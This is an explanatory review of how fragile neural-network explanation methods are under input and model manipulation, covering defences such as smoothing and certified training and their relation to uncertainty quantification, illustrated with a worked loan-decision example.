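# Limits on robust explanations of neural networks, and what they imply for uncertainty quantification

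## Explanations, robustness and uncertainty in neural networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training sets so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The outputs can be accurate even when the reasons for any single one are hard to follow. Explanation methods try to supply those reasons afterwards. They take a trained model and one input, and return a short account of the prediction, usually a score for how much each part of the input mattered.

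Many explanations of neural network predictions are fragile. A small change to the input or the model can leave the prediction the same but greatly change the explanation. Uncertainty quantification, a neighbouring field, measures how far to trust a prediction. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) proposed relating the limits on robust explanations to uncertainty quantification, and researchers have since worked out only parts of the link.

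### Six explanations of one loan decision

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a bank's automated system that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. Under certain circumstances, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation. Suppose that the bank's score is her income in tens of thousands of dollars, times her balance in thousands, divided by 100, and that the bank lends at 0.70 or above. She scores 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.20. A trained network is much more complicated, but this formula is simple enough to apply every explanation method by hand.

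An attribution gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. When the features are the pixels of an image, these numbers can be drawn as a picture called a saliency map. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For this applicant, the gradient is 0.05 per extra $1,000 of balance and 0.04 per extra $10,000 of income. Age is not in the formula, so its gradient is zero.

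The gradient measures only how the output changes very close to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened out. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature moved, and the results always add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the real input's score. The results depend on the baseline, and each set is correct for its own comparison. If the baseline is an empty application, income and balance get 0.10 each. If it is a typical applicant who earns $40,000, has $10,000 in the bank and scores 0.40, income gets +0.07 and balance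 gets −0.27.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. It switches the features from reference values to the applicant's own values in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature causes. Two features give two possible orders. With the typical applicant as the reference, income adds 0.10 if it is switched first and 0.04 if it is switched second, for an average of 0.07. Integrated Gradients gives the same result here because the formula is so simple, but the two methods generally differ on a real network.

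SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, with a little random noise added to each. On the bank's formula the noise cancels and leaves the plain gradient, but on a network whose gradient fluctuates sharply, averaging removes much of the fluctuation. LIME runs the model on random variations of the input and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the outputs, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that SmoothGrad and an unweighted variant of LIME for continuous features converge to the same attribution as the number of samples grows.

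A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year would have received it on £45,000. In our case, the bank advises the applicant to raise her balance to $14,000, which would bring her score to exactly 0.70. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats the difference between the two inputs, here +$10,000 of balance and zero elsewhere, as an attribution, so that results about attributions also apply to counterfactuals.

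### What robustness asks for

In the version by Günther and colleagues, the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34, which assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that people similar to her receive similar advice. She cannot check either assumption from the letter.

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input or the model changes in a way that leaves the prediction almost the same. The condition on the prediction matters because if a model gives two similar applicants very different scores, their explanations should differ too. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates the sensitivity of an explanation from the sensitivity of the model.

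Robustness can fail in several ways. An input manipulation is a small change to the input that alters the explanation but hardly alters the output. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a user could do this to make it seem that a lender relied on a forbidden feature. In a model manipulation, the owner changes the model so that it gives the same outputs on real data but different explanations. A lender could hide discrimination this way. Suppose every real applicant earned $50,000. The bank could then replace its formula with the balance in thousands divided by 20. Every applicant would keep her score, but the gradient for income would drop to zero. This works because realistic inputs fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of possible inputs, and the owner can freely change how the model behaves outside that region.

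Retraining can change an explanation even without an attacker. If the bank retrains its network from different random starting weights, or with another month of records, the new network can be equally accurate but yield a different explanation for the same refusal.

Mathematicians have two standard ways to say that a quantity changes gently. A continuous explanation never jumps: one can keep its change as small as one likes by keeping the change in the input small enough. A Lipschitz bound is stricter and also limits the rate of change:

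‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

Here φ(x) is the explanation at x, the bars denote length, and L is a constant. The gradient of the bank's formula satisfies this condition with L = 0.01, in the formula's own units. No L works for the gradient of |x|, because it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. Networks built from the popular ReLU unit have the same problem, because the unit's output has a similar kink. A certified bound is a proven limit on how much a quantity can change under any allowed perturbation.

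Robustness alone is easy to achieve. If a bank sends every applicant the same letter, "balance 1, income 0", its explanation has L = 0. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) likewise observe in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that minimising sensitivity alone produces a "trivial constant explanation".

Some explanations that vary with the input are also robust. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad has a Lipschitz bound if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds some number G. With noise of standard deviation σ, L = G/σ is enough for any number of features. The paper prints half that, G/(2σ), which is too small because for |x|, where G is 1, the smoothed gradient has a slope of about 0.8/σ near zero. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many noisy copies, but in the paper's experiments on three datasets, a couple of hundred copies were enough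 to give neighbouring inputs nearly the same explanation. More noise makes the explanation steadier, but also makes it describe a wider neighbourhood instead of this one applicant.

So the claim that no explanation method can be robust is false as it stands. A true limit has to specify a usefulness condition that the explanation must also meet, and show that robustness conflicts with it. One candidate is low infidelity. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared difference, over random perturbations of the input, between the change in output that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs. For the loan applicant, the gradient correctly predicts that reducing her balance to zero would lower the output by 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. It predicts a drop of 0.40 if both balance and income are reduced to zero, when the true drop is 0.20. The form letter predicts a drop of 4 from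 the balance alone. Infidelity is one way to measure how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it agrees with what the model computes.

Yeh and colleagues show that moderate smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity, so faithfulness in this sense does not always conflict with robustness. Fokkema and colleagues instead require an attribution to point towards a change that would help the user, and prove that for some continuous models no continuous attribution does so everywhere. Günther and colleagues use informativeness, meaning whether an explanation carries any information about how the model behaves. A limit proved under one of these conditions does not necessarily hold under another.

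### Measuring uncertainty

Uncertainty about a prediction has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, two loan applicants can have identical files, but one repays while the other loses her job and defaults. More files like theirs would not remove this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. It is large where a bank has seen few similar cases, and more data can reduce it.

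A Bayesian neural network represents epistemic uncertainty directly. It replaces a single setting of the weights with a probability distribution over settings, the posterior, and predicts by sampling many settings and averaging their outputs. The spread of the outputs shows how much the predictions of plausible models differ. Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. A Laplace approximation fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, sometimes only those of the last layer. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and measures how much the output varies. Dropout is popular and requires little computation, but according to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), it underestimates epistemic uncertainty, and researchers now generally prefer ensembles and Laplace methods.

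An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting weights. *CLAPS* (2025) lists ensembles as one way to estimate uncertainty without a full posterior, and the usual measure is the variance of the members' predictions. If five networks all score the applicant between 0.19 and 0.21, the epistemic uncertainty of her score looks small. The explanations for her low score may still differ across the five networks, because the networks differ in the same way that retrained models do. A small variance in the predictions therefore does not guarantee that the explanations agree.

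A neural network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy: for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct (Dong, 2023, *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks*). The usual test sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which changes the confidence but never the predicted class. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If 80% of a bank's borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment with 80% confidence for every borrower is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them.

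Conformal prediction can be applied to any model and returns a set of answers instead of one. It sets aside some past cases, measures the model's error on each, and uses those errors to decide how large the set must be to contain the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. For a loan application, the set might contain "repays", "defaults" or both. The guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. An input chosen by an attacker breaks that assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over cases and is not guaranteed for any particular applicant.

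### The proposal of 2020 and the questions within it

All these tools were built for predictions. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) observes that attribution scores often ignore how uncertain the prediction is. In their closing remarks, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest that future research "relate the established limits of robust explanation methods to techniques for uncertainty quantification", but they do not say how. Their paper proves upper bounds on how far an input manipulation can move an explanation, so "established limits" most naturally refers to those bounds rather than to the impossibility theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, which came two years later.

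A bound of that kind resembles an error bar, but it holds even for the worst allowed perturbation, whereas a 90% interval can fail one time in ten, and an attacker looks for those failures. This difference causes much of the difficulty in joining the two fields. The proposal also treats three questions as one, and the difference affects each of them differently.

The uncertainty of an explanation can be expressed as an interval around each attribution, as *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) does with 90% credible intervals on a German credit dataset. The meaning of such an interval depends on which sources of uncertainty it includes. If it reflects only the limited number of queries to the model, it shrinks as the queries increase, even when an applicant with nearly identical data would get a completely different explanation. The uncertainty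 attributions in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) serve a different purpose. They show which input features make the model's predictions uncertain, not how uncertain an explanation is.

Epistemic uncertainty might help reveal manipulated explanations. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong correlations, on tabular data, between epistemic uncertainty and how stable and faithful explanations are. If uncertainty also tended to be high for manipulated inputs or models, it could serve as a warning. But a correlation measured on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about inputs that someone has chosen to deceive.

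Uncertainty estimates may have the same weakness as explanations. Dong notes that the ordinary confidence scores of deep networks are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. If an attacker can shift the explanation while holding the uncertainty estimate steady, the estimate can't be used to detect the manipulation.

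## Changing an explanation by changing the input

Most demonstrations of input manipulation use image classifiers because an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values, each by too little for a person to notice, and because anyone can compare two saliency maps by eye.

### From scrambled maps to chosen ones

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the small change to an image that would most alter its explanation. They limited how much each pixel could change and required the network to keep its predicted label. Their algorithm takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases some measure of the difference between the new and original saliency maps. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. Another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.

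The attacks were tested on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. The explanations were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. Randomly moving every pixel up or down by 8 brightness levels replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most important pixels, and the deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods. Explanations by example were also vulnerable. On a task of telling roses from sunflowers, a perturbation of the same size left only two of the five most influential training images in the top five.

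These attacks mostly scramble an explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set out to replace it with one of their own choosing. They started from an image x and a target map φ*, and used gradient descent to find a nearby image x′ that makes this loss small:

‖φ(x′) − φ*‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here φ is the explanation, g is the network's output, and γ sets how heavily the search penalises a change in the output. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second limits changes in the output. A ReLU network's gradient is constant between kinks, so it gives the search no direction to follow. The researchers therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, during the search, then checked the finished image on the original ReLU network.

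The main experiment tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard pretrained network, using 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each method. Three of the methods were the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. The other three, guided backpropagation, pattern attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation, use special rules to pass scores backwards through the network. In each run, the target was the explanation of a second image, so a picture of a dog, for example, could be given the explanation of a cat picture. For all six methods, the manipulated explanations closely resembled their targets. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the whole vector of class probabilities was on the order of 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results.

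Holding all the class probabilities fixed is a stronger condition than keeping the label, and it would hide the attack from someone who monitors only the outputs. But both attacks compute gradients through the network, so the attacker needs access to its weights, which a loan applicant would rarely have.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

The same thing can happen with two features. Let g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At the point (1.001, 1) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0), because the output depends only on the first feature there. At (1, 1.001) the output is also 1.001, but the gradient is (0, 1). The two points are only 0.0014 apart. The function has a crease along the line x₁ = x₂, where the gradient flips, and a ReLU network has many such creases.

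Each gradient is correct at the input where it is computed. Ghorbani and colleagues make the same observation about saliency maps. They note that the method accurately measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that the network is fragile, not the method.

Smoothing the crease makes the gradient change much less between the two points. Since max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), we can smooth it by replacing the ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which approaches ReLU as β grows. With β = 10, the gradient is (0.5025, 0.4975) at the first point and (0.4975, 0.5025) at the second. It changes by about 0.007, compared with 1.41 without smoothing.

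A general bound lies behind these numbers. The Hessian H is the table of a function's second derivatives, which give the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes as each feature changes. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues consider any path from x to x′. A small step along the path changes the gradient by the Hessian times the step, and adding up these changes gives the total:

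φ(x′) − φ(x) = ∫ H(p(t)) p′(t) dt

Here p(t) is the position on the path and p′(t) is its velocity. No step can change the gradient by more than the size of the Hessian times the length of the step. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, then

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ H* × (length of the path)

The straight line is the shortest path, so H* is a Lipschitz constant for the explanation. The size of the Hessian here is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the smoothed example, the entries near the crease are 2.5 and −2.5, so the norm is 5. The bound is 5 × 0.0014 = 0.007, which matches the actual change. The bound is looser for the bank's formula, where the Frobenius norm is 0.014 but the best possible constant is 0.01.

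The drawback of smoothing is that the new gradient is faithful to the smoothed function but not to the original. The output at both points rises from 1.001 to 1.070, and the explanation now divides the credit almost equally between features, whereas the original function used a single feature.

The 2019 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues contains a geometric version of the bound for inputs with exactly the same output. Such inputs form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient can therefore turn quickly only where the surface bends sharply. Principal curvatures measure how sharply it bends in each direction. The geodesic distance d is the length of the shortest route between two points that stays on the surface. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1 and λ is the largest principal curvature in absolute value, then

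‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(x, x′)

In the smoothed example, the contour has a curvature of about 7.07 near the crease. Multiplying this by 0.0014 gives 0.01, which again matches the actual change in the scaled gradient. On a strongly curved surface, the geodesic distance can be far greater than the straight-line distance, so nearly identical images may have very different explanations. The 2020 bound also covers manipulations that change the output slightly.

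Explanations are easier to change when the input has more dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a single unit that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker changes every input by the same small amount, each in the worst direction, the relative change in the gradient grows with the sum of the absolute weights. When the weight vector has length 1 and its d entries are equal, that sum is √d. It is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, and about 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Consistent with this, the researchers found CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet images. But the single-unit model is only part of the explanation, because it scales every entry of the gradient by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the features unchanged. To reorder the features, the change in the gradient has to point in a different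 direction from the gradient itself. This happens in max(x₁, x₂) because the function adds x₂ to the ReLU term.

### What the bounds can and cannot tell us

The largest Hessian norm over all inputs is hard to compute for a real network. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore bound it by quantities that one can read off directly. For a fully connected network with N layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_N, they prove

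‖H‖ ≤ Σₘ ( ∏_{l≤m} ‖W_l‖² · ∏_{l>m} ‖W_l‖ ) · s₁^(N+m−2) · s₂

The sum runs over the layers m = 1 to N, and s₁ and s₂ are the largest first and second derivatives of the activation function. For softplus, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is β/4. Smaller weights and a smaller β both reduce the bound.

The formula is useful as a design guide but extremely loose as a guarantee. One of their six-layer CIFAR-10 networks has an average weight norm of 11.24 per layer, and its measured Hessian norm averages 92. Putting 11.24 into the formula for every layer gives about 10¹³. This calculation is rough because the network is convolutional and its layers differ, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

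For ReLU networks the second derivative does not exist at the kinks, so the researchers count kinks instead. If P is the product of the weight norms and the path crosses K kinks at constant output, their bound on the change in the gradient is √K · P. But the gradient of such a network has length at most P, so two gradients can differ by at most 2P, and counting kinks improves on this simpler limit only when K is less than four. The change in attribution can therefore be very large but is bounded for a fixed network, contrary to the 2026 survey by Sarpong and Commey, which says an attack can make it arbitrarily large.

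Their survey also classifies Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation as continuous in the input, but the 2019 attack succeeded against both. Continuity therefore offers little protection without a small Lipschitz constant.

All these results are upper bounds on how much an explanation can be manipulated. A large bound does not prove that an attack exists, and the results do not show that robust explanations are impossible. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient is the same everywhere and is a perfectly robust and faithful explanation. The bounds do not require an explanation to be useful. If there is a conflict, it is between keeping a network's curvature low and making it accurate, and only experiments can show how severe it is.

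### Flattening the network

The first remedy changes only the explanation. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the ReLU network for predictions but computed the explanation on a copy with softplus units (β around 1). This largely restored the original explanations of manipulated images. They also attacked the smoothed explanation directly and found it much harder to change than the unsmoothed one. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. They proved that the two methods are equivalent for a single-layer network if the noise has a suitable distribution. Averaging explanations over a Bayesian posterior is another form of smoothing.

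In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues changed the training instead, so that the network making the predictions is itself flatter. They combined weight decay, which penalises large weights, with softplus units in place of ReLUs from the start and an extra loss term that penalises the Hessian norm at the training images. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. They then added Gaussian noise to each test image and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after. A correlation of 1 means that the pattern of the explanation did not change.

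At the strongest noise level, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, the combined techniques raised the mean correlation for the gradient from 0.32 to 0.73. For Integrated Gradients it rose from 0.53 to 0.82, and for layer-wise relevance propagation from 0.91 to 0.98. The cost in accuracy depends on how hard one pushes, as these gradient results show:

| Training | Test accuracy | Correlation |
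|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no remedy | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| Moderate weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Weight decay and softplus (β = 10) | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| The same with a light Hessian penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| The same with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| Strongest setting of all three | 67.76% | 0.94 |

The robust network is more accurate than the original because of weight decay. With the light penalty, accuracy is 0.6 percentage points below that of the best network in the table. The drop to 67.76% was avoidable, since a network with softplus units and a strong Hessian penalty but no weight decay reached the same correlation of 0.94 with an accuracy of 82.40%. On this small task, then, explanations can be made much more stable with little loss of accuracy, but the last part of the improvement requires a large loss.

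### Random noise is not an attacker

The 2020 test used random noise, although the paper's subject is manipulation. If the gradient changes mainly when the input moves in one direction, an attacker who moves the input in that direction changes the gradient about √d times as much as typical random noise of the same length, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, this factor is about 55.

The test also favours the Hessian penalty, because the penalty trains the network on almost the same quantity that the test later measures. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the Hessian norm with little computation during training by multiplying the Hessian H by a random Gaussian vector v, since ‖Hv‖² averages to ‖H‖². To first order, this average is the mean squared change in the gradient under Gaussian noise.

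Layer-wise relevance propagation can be stable under noise and still be vulnerable to attack. It had a correlation of 0.91 on the unprotected network, yet the 2019 attack had made its maps reproduce chosen targets, including in examples from CIFAR-10. Guided backpropagation scored 0.78 without protection, but Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that fail a basic check because their maps change too little when someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. Part of its stability may come from depending too little on the trained weights.

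Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to such tests for another reason. They argue that if a perturbation also changes the output, a change in the explanation may reveal a weakness in the network rather than in the explanation method. In one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy images. They propose comparing explanations only across inputs that are close to the original and have nearly the same score for the predicted class. They train a separate image generator for each input to produce such neighbours, then average the distance between the explanations.

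This objection applies to the noise test, which kept accuracy only roughly constant. It is weaker against the 2019 attack, which kept every class probability almost constant. The proposed measure also has two weaknesses as a test of manipulation. It is an average, so it can miss the rare neighbour that an attacker would look for. The researchers also deliberately allow a large difference in the score in their experiments, which relaxes the condition that motivated the measure.

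Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tested the remedies against optimised attacks. They trained two larger networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that most changed the gradient's direction, with a penalty for changing the output. Their sensitivity score is 0 if the direction of the explanation cannot change and close to 2 if an attack can reverse it.

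An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.61, a turn of roughly 35 degrees. Training with smooth activations reduced this to 0.10, or about 6 degrees, but accuracy fell from 77% to 75%. A penalty on the length of the gradient gave 0.11 and raised accuracy to 84%, but made training about four times slower. A larger learning rate gave 0.10 and an accuracy of 83% with no extra computation. The researchers suggest that training with large steps cannot settle in sharply curved regions of the space of weights, and that flatness with respect to the weights tends to bring flatness with respect to the input. They prove this link only under idealised assumptions about training. The scores also vary widely between images, so a network with a low average can still score high on some of them.

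On ResNet-50, replacing the activations after training gave the lowest sensitivity, 0.00, but reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. In the 2019 method, the original network still makes the predictions, so users would not see this loss, but they would receive a very stable explanation of a network that can no longer do the task. How much this matters depends on the network and on β, and VGG-16 may tolerate the change better.

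The transformer was already less sensitive, at 0.11, so the remedies had little room to improve it. Transformers can also be explained through their attention weights, which determine how much each image patch contributes to the next layer. The remedies often failed to make these explanations more robust. Attention weights must sum to one, and a network that can concentrate nearly all its attention on one patch can also shift it to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that larger learning rates make such concentration possible, so the same remedy can make attention-based explanations easier to manipulate. Removing the requirement that the weights sum to one restored the benefit in some versions, but it required a new architecture that cannot reuse existing pretrained weights.

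### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one. In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) aim to prove that no attack within a given range of inputs can succeed. They let each input feature vary over an interval and carry these intervals through the network, forwards to the output and then backwards to the gradient. This gives an interval for each entry of the gradient that contains every value an attacker could produce within the allowed range. If no explanation inside these intervals resembles the attacker's target, no attack within that range can succeed.

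Suppose each feature in max(x₁, x₂) can be anywhere within 0.001 of 1. Either could be larger, so the first entry of the gradient could be 0 or 1, and its interval is [0, 1]. With softplus at β = 10, the interval shrinks to about [0.495, 0.505]. The method is fast, taking about as much computation as four forward passes, but its intervals can be wider than necessary, though never too narrow. They tend to widen from layer to layer, and for an ordinary deep network they soon become too wide to prove anything.

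Wicker and colleagues therefore add the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. In their test on the German Credit dataset, the attacker tries to make gender appear among the five most important features, so that the lender seems to discriminate. Several kinds of training resisted the attack reasonably well, but only theirs produced proofs of robustness, and it did not reduce accuracy. On chest X-rays, a normally trained network also withstood the attacks very well, but the certification method could prove nothing about it.

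Certifying the explanations reduced accuracy more on images, by 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on pictures of skin conditions and 20% on blood cells. The share of blood cell images with certified explanations rose from zero to 73%. The networks were small, and the images were 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers could not extend the method to VGG-16, the network in the 2019 attack, because the intervals become too loose.

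Certified training makes a network more robust by making it more nearly linear around each input. At the extreme, in a two-dimensional example, it produced a linear classifier, whose explanation is the same for every input. Milder settings kept more information in the explanations. When researchers corrupted training labels so that networks would learn to discriminate, the gradients of the certified networks showed the reliance on the sensitive feature more clearly than those of the other networks.

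### A bound used as an error bar

A certified interval around an attribution can serve as an error bar in one case, when the size of the input error is known. Suppose the bank knows the applicant's balance only to within $500. In its formula, the gradient for income is the balance in thousands divided by 100, so the attribution of 0.04 is uncertain by 0.005 in either direction. Multiplying the input error of 0.5 (in $1,000s) by the gradient's Lipschitz constant of 0.01, which bounds the Hessian, gives the same guaranteed error bar.

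Ordinary uncertainty estimates may not reveal a fragile explanation. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) is completely known and has no randomness, so its epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are both zero. Yet its gradient flips between two inputs that are 0.0014 apart. More data would not prevent this, since the function is already known.

The width of a credible interval depends on the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, whereas the width of a certified interval depends on how large a perturbation someone chooses to allow. The guarantee does not cover larger perturbations. Wicker and colleagues can also let the weights vary, by 2.5% in their medical tests, but they note that for any such range, some network outside it will corrupt the explanation.

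## Changing an explanation by changing the model

A model's builder can usually choose among many sets of weights that give nearly the same predictions on real inputs. A single change to the model can alter the explanation of every prediction it makes, whereas an attacker who alters inputs has to start again for each input.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, further trained three pretrained ImageNet classifiers, adding a penalty on the explanations to the usual classification loss. One version of the penalty pushed the explanation towards the image border, wherever the object was. The researchers applied it to Grad-CAM, which combines a late layer's activations with gradients to produce a coarse saliency map. By their criterion, it succeeded on 89% of 10,000 validation images for VGG19, 97% for ResNet50 and 82% for DenseNet121.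 Accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

Another penalty swapped the explanations of two classes, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine. The swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 when the penalty used layer-wise relevance propagation, but almost never for DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether one altered network really relied on different pixels by disturbing pixels in order of importance. When they followed the original map, performance fell almost equally in the original and altered networks. When they followed the altered map, it fell less than with a random order. The altered network was still using the old evidence, so its new map was misleading. SmoothGrad was much harder to manipulate. Changing its maps convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true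 class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10 points.

### What the data leave undetermined

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that such a manipulation need not cost any accuracy at all. A two-feature example shows why. Suppose a bank records income and income tax, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and tax is always 40% of income. All real applicants then lie on a line in the plane of possible inputs. Let the score be 0.1 × income, so that the gradient is 0.1 for income and 0 for tax. Since 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add any multiple λ of it without changing a single real score:

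score = 0.1 × income + λ (0.4 × income − tax)

The gradient is 0.1 + 0.4λ for income and −λ for tax. With λ = −0.25, the score simplifies to 0.25 × tax, so income seems not to matter. But the bank cannot change the slope along the line. For every λ, adding 1 unit of income and the corresponding 0.4 units of tax raises the score by 0.1.

Each gradient is correct for its own formula. The formulas give different outputs only for applicants who do not exist, such as someone who earns $50,000 and pays no tax.

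The general theorem replaces the line with a smooth, possibly curved data manifold of dimension d inside an input space of dimension D. It assumes that d is much smaller than D, that the manifold is closed (it contains its limit points), and that the model's slopes are bounded. Under these assumptions, for any target explanation, there is another model that has exactly the same outputs on the manifold and whose explanation differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This error is measured after scaling both explanations so that their entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The theorem covers the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

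The proof generalises the trick with tax. Near any point of the manifold, one can choose coordinates so that the first d run along the manifold and the others are zero on it. The new model is

G(x) = g(x₁, …, x_d) + Σ vᵢ xᵢ, summed over i = d+1 to D

The added sum is zero on the manifold, but its slope in each remaining direction is vᵢ, which whoever builds the model can choose freely. A smooth weighting then joins these local pieces into one function. The explanation can differ from the target only in the d directions along the manifold, by at most 1 in each, which gives the bound d/D.

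For Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, Anders and colleagues worked with 30 manifold dimensions out of 784, so the bound is 0.038. This bound is weaker than it looks, because even a blank map can meet it. For example, a target with 0.5 on a tenth of its pixels and zero elsewhere has a mean square of only 0.025. But the builder can also make the off-manifold slopes so steep that they dominate the rescaled map. The map then cannot reproduce the part of the target that lies along the manifold, but it can reproduce the rest. For a target unrelated to the data, the missing part is about 4% of its squared length.

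Here, an explanation is useful only if it is faithful to the model's slope in every direction, including directions in which real inputs never vary. The theorem therefore does not apply to a form letter, which stays the same however the bank changes its model.

### From a biased lender to a picture of "42"

Anders and colleagues first applied the idea to a simulated lender whose score weights gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1. They added tax as a third feature and set λ to 1,000. Gender's weight stayed at 0.9, but income's rose to 400.1 and tax received −1,000. Gender's share of the total absolute weight therefore fell from 90% to less than 0.1%, although no applicant's decision changed.

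For neural networks, the researchers could not write down the altered model, so they trained it to match both the original network's outputs and a target explanation, a picture of the number 42. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10. On test images, the similarity between the altered explanations and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single altered network was enough to manipulate the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

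In practice, the outputs did not match perfectly, and accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the two simpler datasets and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. An auditor who had only the altered network would have no reason to notice such a small drop.

### Keeping only the directions along the manifold

In response, Anders and colleagues propose projecting the explanation onto the manifold's tangent space, the set of directions in which an input can move slightly and still look like real data. In the tax example, the projection gives about 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax, whatever λ is. For the biased lender, it restores gender to 88% of the total in both the honest and the altered model.

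Two models that agree exactly on the manifold have identical projected gradients there, but this isn't guaranteed if they agree only approximately. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000t) along the manifold, where t is the distance travelled, changes the output by at most 0.001 but the slope by as much as 1. Ruling out such changes in slope requires a limit on curvature, as with input manipulations. The guarantee for Integrated Gradients also requires the whole path from the baseline to lie on the manifold, which a straight line between two images rarely does.

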